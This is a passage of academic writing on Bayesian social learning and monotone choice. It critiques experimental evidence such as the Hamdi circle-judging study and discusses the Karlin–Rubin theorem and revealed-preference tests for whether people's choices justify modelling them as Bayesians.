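Augenblick and colleagues also looked for the pattern in betting and financial markets, where nobody can observe the strength of the news. They used the fact that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If a market's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and back, movement is 0.02 but uncertainty hasn't fallen. When movement regularly exceeds the fall in uncertainty, the market is overreacting. In data on more than 20,000 sporting events and on options on the S&P 500 share index, movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty long before the outcome, when news is usually weak. Close to the outcome, movement tended to be smaller than the fall in uncertainty.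 This extends the finding about the size of belief changes beyond the laboratory, but we can't check whether beliefs rose when the news was better, because we don't observe the signals.

A later version of the paper adds a naturalistic experiment. Its abstract, which Lewis (2024) reprints in *Learn From It*, describes a model in which people know which direction to update but not exactly how far. This resembles the distinction between order and magnitude in the theory of monotone choice.

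### Answers that drift towards the middle

In one experiment in *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023), 500 participants estimated the chance that a computer had drawn coloured balls from one bag rather than another. The prior probability of a bag ranged from 1 to 99 per cent, and participants saw one, three or five balls. They also stated how likely it was that the correct answer lay within one percentage point of theirs, and expressed some doubt in 93 per cent of cases.

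The median answer rose with the correct one but was too close to 50 per cent, so people overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. The more doubt they expressed, the less their answers responded to the correct probability. Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when people valued gambles. When the chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points, people with no doubt raised their stated value by about 7 per cent of the prize, while those who put their chance of being wrong at 50 per cent raised it by about 4 per cent of the prize.

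They explain this with a simple formula:

average answer = λ × correct answer + (1 − λ) × default answer.

The default is an intermediate answer that a person would give without thinking, and λ is lower when she finds the problem harder. Because λ is positive, the average answer rises with the correct one if λ stays the same. But λ can differ between problems. When Enke and Graeber made some problems harder by writing the probabilities as arithmetic expressions or adding a further stage of chance, answers moved closer to the middle.

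Better evidence can therefore lead to a lower average answer if it is harder to interpret. If the default is 50 per cent, the correct answer is 75 per cent and λ is 0.9, the average answer is 72.5 per cent. If better evidence raises the correct answer to 80 per cent but its complexity reduces λ to 0.5, the average answer is 65 per cent. On this account, a doctor might respond less to a strong result in an unfamiliar format than to a weaker one in a familiar format. An experiment that presents every signal in the same way will not detect this effect.

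The default also depends on how researchers ask the question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, shows that changing an uninformative default in the design changes the beliefs people report in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. So we should be cautious about treating the size of the drift as a property of people's beliefs. Comparisons of order are safer, as long as every signal comes with the same question and default.

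People can also respond weakly to their own beliefs. Yang, an economist at Harvard, studied investors who were unsure how their beliefs about returns should affect their portfolios. This uncertainty weakened both the link between the returns they expected and the amounts they invested, and their response to new information. Such an investor may come to expect higher returns and still leave her portfolio almost unchanged. Her choices would be consistent with a monotone rule, but an observer could learn little about her signal from them.

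Averages and medians can hide large differences between people. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) compares stated and Bayesian beliefs across many combinations of signal probabilities. The two are positively correlated, but people's answers to the same problem vary widely, especially when the correct answer is close to 0 or 100 per cent. Positive correlation is weaker than monotone choice, as we saw with the signal whose middle value was better news than its highest. Testing monotone choice requires comparing the same person's responses to different signals.

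### Learning from someone else's choice

Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, studied people who act in sequence, each with a private signal that can take a continuous range of values. Participants chose a cutpoint, and the value of the signal then determined which of two actions the experimenters carried out for them. A cutpoint reveals far more than a single action does, but a participant who can report only one cutpoint cannot express a rule that switches from the low action to the high action and back as the signal rises. The design therefore imposes monotone choice in the private signal and can't provide evidence that people choose this way.

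Asking people for their cutpoints can show whether they respond correctly to other people's actions. Suppose two people each receive a number drawn evenly from −10 to 10, and the high action pays if the sum is positive. If the first person takes the high action, her number is positive and equals 5 on average. The second should therefore take the high action whenever his number exceeds −5, whereas someone who ignored her choice would use a cutpoint of 0. Çelen and Kariv found that the second participants in their experiment sharply undervalued the first participants' decisions, so their cutpoints moved too little.

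De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment*, measured beliefs directly. An object was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each participant drew a ball whose colour matched the value 70 per cent of the time, then stated a number from 0 to 100. She maximised her average payment by stating the probability, in per cent, that she believed the object was worth 100. When the ball's colour indicated the high value, Bayes' rule gives 70. About 35 per cent of the answers were within five points of this, 9 per cent were exactly 50 and 13 per cent were 100.

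Only 3.5 per cent of the 1,380 first decisions moved in the opposite direction to the signal. The median answer matched Bayes' rule, but answers varied widely. De Filippis and colleagues computed the weight each answer gave to the signal, with 1 as the Bayesian weight. A quarter of the weights were below 0.73 and a quarter were above 2.05, which correspond to beliefs of about 65 and 85 after a good signal. The experiment shows that people know which colour is good news, but this is a basic test of monotone choice because the signal had only two values.

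A second participant then saw the first one's number and stated her own belief, drew a ball herself, and stated her belief again. The median weight on her ball was 0.96, close to the Bayesian value, when it agreed with her first belief, and 1.70 when it contradicted that belief. More than 70 per cent of the answers after a contradicting signal were on the side of the participant's own ball, although in theory one good and one bad signal of equal strength cancel out and leave the belief at 50.

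De Filippis and colleagues ruled out the explanation that people always overweight contradicting evidence. In a control treatment, 36 participants each drew both balls themselves, and the median weight on a contradicting ball was exactly 1.

They propose instead that the second participant considers several theories of how reliable the first one is. At each stage, she selects the theory under which her observations are most likely, then applies Bayes' rule. A contradicting ball makes her switch to a theory in which the first participant is less reliable, and she withdraws the trust she had placed in that person. In a further treatment with 56 students, the second participant instead stated the chance that the first had drawn a good ball. If she knew that 3.5 per cent of first answers go the wrong way, a contradicting ball should lower her estimate only from 96.5 to 95.2 per cent, but participants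 lowered it substantially.

In the published version, *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, de Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) note that the results conflict with full Bayesian updating. The cautious decision maker with two advisers used that rule to revise her set of priors.

The switch between theories may also produce a reversal. A companion to the central theorem shows that, for a fixed signal, a more favourable prior never leads to a lower action. Here the second participant's first belief is her prior when she draws the ball. De Filippis and colleagues report median weights, which we can convert into beliefs for cases in which the first participant named a number above 50 and the second then drew a bad ball.

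| Number the first participant named | Second participant's first belief | Her belief after a bad ball | Bayes' rule from the same first belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 66.7 | 60 | 38 | 39 |
| 66.7 to 83.4 | 68 | 43 | 48 |
| Above 83.4 | 75 | 36 | 57 |

The first belief rises from row to row, but the second participant's final belief rises and then falls, and is lowest when the predecessors are most confident. This suggests a reversal but doesn't prove one, because the medians come from partly different sets of choices. Any reversal would be in the response to another person's opinion. The response to the private signal has the right direction, since a bad ball lowers the belief in every row.

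All these experiments on beliefs use two possible states, so participants never see evidence like the guidebook's recommendation, which favoured a middle state over both others. The experiments therefore don't show whether people respond to such evidence in the right order.

### Judging circles in pairs

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles support their claim with an experiment at the University of British Columbia, which Hamdi, Solman and colleagues describe in full in *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014). In September and October 2013, 36 psychology students worked in pairs on 1,658 trials. In each trial, they saw two four-by-four grids of circles and judged which grid's circles had the larger average diameter. The averages differed by only 4 to 8 per cent. Hamdi and colleagues chose this range so that people would do little better than chance at a single glance.

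One student, chosen at random, answered first. The other saw that answer and the circles, then gave her own, and they took turns until neither had changed her answer for three rounds. They didn't have to agree, but they did in 1,102 trials (66 per cent). Both settled on the right answer in 32 per cent of all trials, or about half of those in which they agreed.

Hamdi and colleagues then fitted a model of Bayesian social learning. They assumed equal priors and two private signals, one for each side, and searched for signal probabilities and costs that would reproduce a success rate of 50 per cent among the pairs that agreed. They obtained this table:

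| Larger grid | Chance of a "left" signal | Chance of a "right" signal | Cost of answering left | Cost of answering right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2 | 0 |

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles observe that the signal probabilities are TP2 and that the costs satisfy single crossing. They conclude that the students "made monotone and ordinal decisions".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody recorded the students' private signals. To see whether a choice rises with a signal, we need to observe both. Here the signals are part of the model, which assumes that each student responds to them by minimising expected cost. Given the fitted numbers, the theorem then implies monotone choice. The fit would be a test only if some pattern in the students' answers could have led to a different conclusion.

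Almost no pattern of answers could have violated TP2 or single crossing. Any two-by-two table of signal probabilities is TP2 once we label the signals suitably, and single crossing holds as long as a correct answer has a smaller penalty than a wrong one. The students' answers can't determine the size of the penalty either, because when both mistakes are penalized equally, a penalty of 2 leads to the same choices as a penalty of 1 or 100. Hamdi and colleagues also fitted all these numbers to one success rate, which many other combinations could match.

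The fitted table doesn't even reproduce that rate in the standard model of social learning, where each judgement uses a fresh signal and everyone interprets earlier answers correctly. The first student would be right 60 per cent of the time on average, and later students would do at least as well because they could copy her. The group would settle on the right answer in about 49 per cent of cases when the left grid is larger and 78 per cent when the right grid is larger, or 63 per cent on average. The model also implies that everyone eventually gives the same answer, but a third of the pairs never agreed. Students who mistook answers copied from their own for independent support would behave differently, but Hamdi and colleagues didn't report a separate fit for that case.

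A simpler explanation fits the figures better. If both students guess at random and one then copies the other in a third of the trials, they will agree in 67 per cent of trials, and half of these agreements will be right. Their guesses don't depend on the circles, so there is no private signal for the choices to rise with. This explanation is probably too simple, but we can't rule it out from the agreement and success rates.

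The evidence of social influence has similar problems. Hamdi and colleagues treat agreement as herding, but two students who guessed independently would agree half the time. They also report that 60 per cent of participants changed their first judgement after seeing their partner's answer, and attribute the changes to the partner. But the task is so hard that a second look at the circles can change a person's mind without the partner's influence. The share who held firm is also inconsistent, at 40 per cent in the text but 60 per cent in the table of response times. Those who held firm took 861 milliseconds on average, compared with 1,058 for the others.

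Krishnamurthy and Hoiles are more careful about the effect of counting the same evidence twice. The answers followed a pattern that allowed this error in 79 per cent of trials, and in 21 per cent someone also changed her answer. They say they can't be certain that double counting caused the changes without the private observations.

The same experiment could have tested monotone choice more directly. The experimenters knew the diameters, so they could have used the measured difference between the grids as a stand-in for the private signal. The differences ran from 8 per cent in favour of the left grid to 8 per cent in favour of the right. If students choose monotonically, the share who answer "right" before seeing a partner's answer should never fall, on average, as the difference shifts towards the right grid. To find out whether students also think in categories, the experimenters would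 need many more differences, including large ones, and enough answers from each student to tell a jump from a smooth rise.

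## Does monotone behaviour justify modelling a person as a Bayesian?

Krishnamurthy and Hoiles think that modelling people as Bayesians would be justified if better experiments confirmed that people take higher actions after better signals. They argue that Bayesian agents choose monotonically when the signal has the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLR) and the costs are submodular. People who also choose monotonically therefore "mimic" Bayesian agents, which makes the Bayesian model a useful idealisation even if nobody follows it exactly. They make the same argument about opinion polls that ask voters who they expect to win. In their view, a voter whose belief rises with her evidence mimics a Bayesian update.

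The theorem derives monotone choice from Bayes' rule, so it doesn't show that someone who chooses monotonically is a Bayesian. A diner who recommends every restaurant that at least two of her three friends liked chooses monotonically, but she may never have thought about a prior or a loss function. Her behaviour is evidence for the Bayesian model only if people who aren't Bayesians are less likely to behave this way. The argument for modelling her as a Bayesian would be stronger if monotone rules were hard to justify without a prior, or if we could tell from someone's choices that she had updated correctly.

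### Good rules without a prior

According to the complete class theorem of Karlin and Rubin, for any decision rule there is a monotone one that does at least as well in every state. This gives people a reason to use monotone rules even if they have no prior. The theorem requires MLR and a condition on the losses. As Quah and Strulovici describe this condition, the loss in each state first falls and then rises as the action increases, and the action that minimizes the loss never decreases as the state rises.

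With two actions, the condition on the losses is single crossing, and the proof is short. Let φ(y) be the probability that the original rule takes action 2 after signal y, and let x₀ be the highest state in which action 2 has a larger loss than action 1. (If there is no such state, always taking action 2 is at least as good as any other rule.) Let φ* be a threshold rule that takes action 2 above some signal t and action 1 below it. Choose t so that both rules take action 2 with the same probability in state x₀, which may require randomising at t.

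For a state x above x₀, let R(y) = B(x,y)/B(x₀,y), assuming that all the likelihoods are positive. Under MLR, R(y) never falls as y rises. The threshold rule takes action 2 at most as often as the original below t and at least as often above it, so

[φ*(y) − φ(y)] × [R(y) − R(t)] ≥ 0 for every signal y.

Multiplying the inequality by B(x₀,y) and summing over the signals cancels the terms with R(t), because the two rules take action 2 equally often in x₀. This leaves the difference between how often they take it in state x. The threshold rule therefore takes action 2 at least as often as the other rule in every state above x₀, where action 2 costs no more than action 1. In states below x₀, where action 2 costs more, the ratio falls with the signal and the inequality reverses, so the threshold rule takes action 2 no more often than the other rule.

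Suppose a diner distrusts unanimous praise and recommends a restaurant only after exactly two favourable reports out of three. A recommendation is right for fair and good restaurants and wrong for poor ones. She could instead recommend every time after three favourable reports and eleven times in twelve after two.

| Rule | Chance of recommending a poor restaurant | A fair one | A good one |
|---|---|---|---|
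| Only after exactly two | 0.096 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| After three, and usually after two | 0.096 | 0.469 | 0.864 |

The second rule makes no more mistakes about poor restaurants and far fewer about good ones, whatever the prior.

Quah and Strulovici extend the theorem to all losses that satisfy interval dominance, and therefore to single crossing with any number of actions. They assume a continuous signal, which makes randomising unnecessary. In their proof, a non-monotone rule wastes information because it gives the same results as a monotone rule applied to a less accurate signal. They also show that the payoff distribution of the monotone rule that replaces it first-order dominates the original in every state. A fund manager can therefore replace any investment rule with a monotone one that leaves none of her investors worse off, even if they differ in their priors and attitudes to risk.

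The theorem also covers people who reject priors. Suppose a health planner sees how many people recovered in a trial of a new treatment and must then decide what share of patients should receive it. She might choose the rule with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between her result and the best possible result in the true state. If such a rule exists, there is a monotone rule with the same maximum regret.

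The cautious decision maker with two advisers, who took action 2 after a low reading and action 1 after a high one, is not a counterexample. She chose after seeing the reading. If she had compared whole rules in advance, she could have chosen to take action 2 after every high reading and eight times in nine after a low one. That rule has the same expected cost as her actual choices in states 1 and 2, and an expected cost 1 lower in state 3.

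Karlin and Rubin's theorem makes it more plausible that sensible people choose monotonically. But it also makes monotone choice weaker evidence that a person has a prior, because a planner who minimises regret has as much reason to choose monotonically as a Bayesian does.

### When some prior makes a monotone rule optimal

If there are two states and two actions, and each action is best in a different state, then every cutpoint rule is optimal for some prior. This is because we can choose prior odds that make a Bayesian switch actions at that cutpoint. Quah and Strulovici use this fact to prove a result about the value of information.

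In some larger problems too, every monotone rule is optimal for some prior. One example is the ratings problem with squared error, which has 15 monotone rules. Even the odd-looking rule 1, 1, 1, 3 is best for a diner who gives "poor", "fair" and "good" probabilities of 0.92, 0.02 and 0.06. If we don't know the prior of a diner who follows a monotone rule in this problem, we can't tell from her choices whether she is a Bayesian.

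Monotone behaviour does not in general justify modelling a person as a Bayesian, because a monotone rule can have more cutpoints than the prior can adjust independently. Suppose a doctor can do nothing, order more tests or treat. Her losses from these actions are 0, 1 and 5 if the patient is healthy, and 5, 1 and 0 if he is ill. She sees a reading y, which is normal with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones. A Bayesian orders tests when the posterior odds of illness are between 1/4 and 4. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is y − 1/2, so changing the prior moves both cutpoints by the same amount and they stay ln 16, or about 2.77, apart. A monotone rule with a different gap between its cutpoints is therefore not optimal for any prior under these losses.

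A doctor with cutpoints at 0 and 1 chooses monotonically, but no prior makes her rule optimal, because cutpoints at −0.89 and 1.89 would reduce her expected loss from 1.13 to 0.93 whether the patient is healthy or ill. We can detect her mistake only if we know her loss function and see her readings.

### What a record of choices can show

An analyst usually can't see a person's signal. In *Testing Single Crossing Property with Stochastic Choice Data*, Bhatt (2025) asks what the analyst can infer from how often the person takes each action in each state. For example, the analyst might have a diner's past recommendations and later learn how good each restaurant was. Bhatt assumes finitely many states and actions, with at least as many actions as states. The analyst knows the prior π(x) and the frequency q(a|x) of action a in state x, but not the costs or the signal.

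Bhatt proves that the data could have come from a Bayesian with single-crossing utility and an MLR signal if and only if the data are MLR-ordered, with actions in place of signals. The result requires the strict forms of the conditions, since someone indifferent between two actions can choose between them in any pattern.

With two states and two actions, the data are MLR-ordered when the person takes the higher action more often in the higher state. Suppose one restaurant in ten is good and the rest are poor. A diner recommends 89.6 per cent of the good ones and 10.4 per cent of the poor ones, and warns against the others. She loses 1 unit of utility from a wrong recommendation and K units from a wrong warning. If she is Bayesian, recommending must be at least as good on average as warning when she recommends, so 0.9 × 0.104 ≤ 0.1 × 0.896 × K. Warning must be at least as good when she warns,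 so 0.9 × 0.896 ≥ 0.1 × 0.104 × K. Any K between about 1.04 and 77.5 satisfies both conditions. Bhatt also shows that with two states, only single-crossing utility can explain MLR-ordered data.

For more states and actions, one half of the proof follows from the central theorem. A Bayesian with these costs and signals chooses monotonically, and grouping the signals that lead to the same action preserves MLR. For the other half, we must construct a signal and costs that fit the data. Bhatt uses the actions themselves as the signal, as if the person received a private message telling her which action to take. The posterior after message a is proportional to π(x)q(a|x), so the messages have MLR when the data do. Bhatt then constructs the costs for one pair of neighbouring actions at a time, adding restrictions so that their sums still satisfy single crossing.

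A simpler construction also works if every action has a positive frequency in every state. Let o(a) be the posterior odds, after message a, that the state is above a single fixed threshold. If the data are MLR-ordered, o(a) never falls as a rises, so we can choose a number k(a) between o(a − 1) and o(a). Suppose the step from action a − 1 to action a lowers the payoff by k(a) in states up to the threshold and raises it by 1 in states above it. This step is worthwhile when the odds are above k(a), so after message a, the person gains from every step up to a and from none beyond it.

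These invented costs can differ greatly from the real ones. The ratings 1, 2, 2, 3 came from squared error and equal priors. Suppose instead that a diner only cares whether a restaurant is good. Ratings 1, 2 and 3 cost her 0, 0.1 and 1.1 if it is not good, and 2, 1 and 0 if it is. She still gives the ratings 1, 2, 2, 3 after the same reports, so we cannot tell from her choices in this problem which costs she has. The invented costs are also submodular, so with positive frequencies, any data that fit single crossing also fit submodular costs.

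### Tests with known costs and visible signals

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, characterise Bayesian choice without requiring the actions or states to have an order. A Bayesian can't lower her expected cost by replacing one action with another every time she takes it. For all actions a and b,

Σₓ π(x) q(a|x) [c(x,a) − c(x,b)] ≤ 0.

Bhatt's proof relies on their theorem that the data fit some Bayesian if and only if some cost function satisfies these inequalities, at least one strictly.

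If the costs can be any function of the state and the action, this condition rules out very little. Bhatt says it is not known whether a solution exists in general, but we can construct one whenever two actions lead to different posteriors. Let the cost of each action be the squared error of its posterior as a forecast of the state. The average cost is lowest for the forecast that matches the true probabilities, so each action is best when the person takes it. Even a diner who mostly recommends poor restaurants therefore fits the Bayesian model if we assume they have unusual tastes.

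The inequalities are much more restrictive when we know the costs, as in an experiment with fixed prizes. Suppose the diner who recommended 89.6 per cent of good restaurants considers both mistakes equally bad, so that K = 1. About 51 per cent of her recommendations are for poor restaurants, so she would do better to recommend nothing. These frequencies would arise if she heard the usual three reports and recommended after two or three favourable ones, as if good and poor restaurants were equally common. A Bayesian who knew that only one in ten was good would recommend only after three. The diner passes Bhatt's test but fails Caplin and Martin's. She violates the central assumption that Caplin and Martin, in the working paper that preceded their article, call rational expectations, meaning that people understand how their perceptions relate to the consequences of their choices.

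We can also test for monotone choice when we observe the variable a person responds to, such as a price. *Nonparametric analysis of monotone choice* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2018) considers a finite record of one person's choices at different values of that variable. If the available actions are always the same, the choices fit a preference with strict single crossing exactly when a higher value never leads to a lower action. If the available actions vary, we also have to check which ones were available each time. Suppose a power station must produce at least the 40 units it has contracted to supply, and it produces 70 when the price is 50. Later the price is 60, its contracts cover only 20 units, and it produces 50. This violates the condition because it could have produced either 50 or 70 both times. Producing 30 the second time would not violate it, because the earlier contracts ruled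 out producing so little the first time.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that such data can't distinguish single crossing from interval dominance if the available actions always form an unbroken stretch. They also say that the preferences they recover are only ordinal. A later version, *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games with monotone best responses* (Lazzati, Quah and Shirai, 2023), studies firms that choose whether to enter a market and notes that the data can't reveal more than ordinal preferences. Neither test requires the person to have a prior or to use Bayes' rule.

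When we see only how a population chooses in each state, the data are consistent with monotone choice by each person from a fixed set of actions if they satisfy first-order dominance, which is weaker than Bhatt's condition. Suppose the shares who take actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in a low state and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 in a high one. A mixed population of people who see the state and choose monotonically could produce these shares. One Bayesian with an MLR signal and single-crossing utility could not, because the ratio of the high-state share to the low-state share falls from 4 for action 2 to 1.25 for action 3. Pooled data from different people can therefore fail Bhatt's test even if each person's data would pass it.

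### Wrong cutpoints pass the test

A person who updates wrongly but monotonically also produces MLR-ordered data. To prove this for two actions, suppose she takes action 2 whenever her signal is at least t, for any reason at all. Let h(x) be the chance that she takes action 2 in state x, and l(x) the chance that she takes action 1. For a higher state x′, any signal y below t and any signal y′ at or above t, MLR gives

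B(x′,y) B(x,y′) ≤ B(x,y) B(x′,y′).

Adding up over all such pairs of signals gives

l(x′) h(x) ≤ l(x) h(x′).

The odds of action 2 are therefore at least as high in the higher state, so the data are MLR-ordered. The proof doesn't use the prior, the costs or Bayes' rule, and it holds for every t. Bhatt's proof for the general case assumes only that actions rise with the signal, so it also covers wrong cutpoints when there are more actions.

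With two actions, a person can pass the test even if she picks a new cutpoint at random each time, because she still takes the higher action at least as often in higher states. A rule that isn't monotone can pass too. The diner who distrusted unanimous praise recommended poor, fair and good restaurants with probabilities 0.096, 0.375 and 0.384, which rise with quality. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a person chose monotonically, let alone that she updated correctly.

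### What the idealisation can be used for

Some uses of the Bayesian model depend only on the direction of people's responses, so they work whether or not people are Bayesians. If diners follow a fixed monotone rule and their signals have the MLR property, a higher rating is better news about the restaurant, wherever the cutpoints are. Monotonicity also leaves far fewer rules to consider for an observer who doesn't know the cutpoints.

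Judgements about welfare do depend on the cutpoints. The diner who treated good and poor restaurants as equally common is wrong about 10.4 per cent of restaurants, while a Bayesian with the same reports would be wrong about 5.6 per cent. An analyst who assumes she is a Bayesian will conclude that she minds wrong warnings more than wrong recommendations. He will then see no reason to tell her how rare good restaurants are, although knowing this would nearly halve her mistakes.

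The timing of cascades depends on the cutpoints too. In the earlier example, with equal priors and two possible states, Bayesian diners who all recommended the restaurant fell into a cascade at the fifth diner. Suppose a website now posts the correct odds after each recommendation, but diners may give them too little weight. A diner who gives them half weight acts as if they were their square root. If everyone recommends the restaurant, the results are:

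| Weight on the posted odds | First diner who ignores her own reports | Odds of "good" at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Full (Bayesian) | Fifth | 72 |
| Half | Ninth | About 5,200 |
| None | Never | – |

In every row, a diner's choice never falls when her reports improve or when the posted odds rise. All these diners therefore fit Krishnamurthy and Hoiles's description of people who mimic Bayesians. But a cascade on a recommendation is wrong roughly once in 73 times in the first row and once in 5,200 in the second, and there is no cascade in the third.

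An observer who assumes the wrong cutpoints will also misread individual actions. Suppose the first diner recommends the restaurant and the second warns against it. If the second is a Bayesian, she heard no favourable reports, and the probability that the restaurant is good falls to 12 per cent. If she ignored the first diner, she may have heard one favourable report, and the correct probability is 50 per cent.

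This is a problem for the rating system that Krishnamurthy and Hoiles design, because it treats each recommendation as the choice of a Bayesian. Their method for removing double counting in opinion polls also needs correct magnitudes. Suppose Ann tells Bob and Carol her belief, and each combines it with independent evidence. The pollster adds Bob's and Carol's log odds and subtracts Ann's once, so her evidence counts once. If Bob and Carol each give Ann's belief double weight, their beliefs still rise with hers, as they should, but her evidence counts three times after the subtraction. If it justified odds of 4 to 1, it contributes odds of 64 to 1.

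Comparisons of how well informed people are can go wrong in a similar way. Bhatt proposes to infer from two people's choices that one has better information than the other. Suppose two diners hear the same three reports about each restaurant. The first recommends a restaurant if at least two reports are favourable. The second tosses a coin to decide whether to require one favourable report or three. The first recommends 90 per cent of good restaurants and 10 per cent of poor ones, while the second recommends 75 per cent of good ones and 25 per cent of poor ones. By Bhatt's criterion the first diner is better informed, although both have the same information and she only uses it better.

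### Does a model only need to predict?

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of idealisations like this in a 1953 essay on method in economics. He compared people to an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if he knew the formulas of mechanics. He argued that we should judge a model by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, the fact that diners do not calculate posteriors would not count against the Bayesian model.

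The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered in 1992 that we also need to look at how a model works. He compared Friedman's position to buying a used car after only a road test. Looking under the bonnet helps us judge how the car will perform in conditions we haven't tried. We wouldn't need to look if we already knew how it would perform on every future trip.

Even by Friedman's standard, monotone choice supports only the predictions that follow from monotonicity. The three groups of diners in the table all respond in the same direction, which gives us no reason to prefer the Bayesian model to the others. To predict when a cascade will start, we need evidence about how much weight people give to public information, and the laboratory studies suggest that they often give it too little. Friedman's billiard player learns from every missed shot, but a diner rarely finds out whether the restaurants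 she avoided were good, so we have less reason to expect practice to correct her cutpoints.

In their 2018 chapter, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles accept that Bayesian social learning is a highly stylised account of individuals, and they look for a data-based justification in revealed preference. They use Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a finite record of responses to outside influences, such as purchases at different prices, could have come from someone who maximises a utility function. They illustrate it with data from a student auction, Ontario's electricity market and Twitter. But the test has no hidden state or private signal, so data that pass it would support the assumption that people maximise utility, but not that they update by Bayes' rule.

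An observer can often apply Bayes' rule to a diner's ratings without assuming that she is Bayesian herself. If he has past ratings of restaurants whose quality he later learned, he can use the observed frequencies q(a|x) instead of the probabilities he would derive from the diner's supposed costs and prior. If diners respond to earlier ratings, he needs separate frequencies for each level of public opinion.
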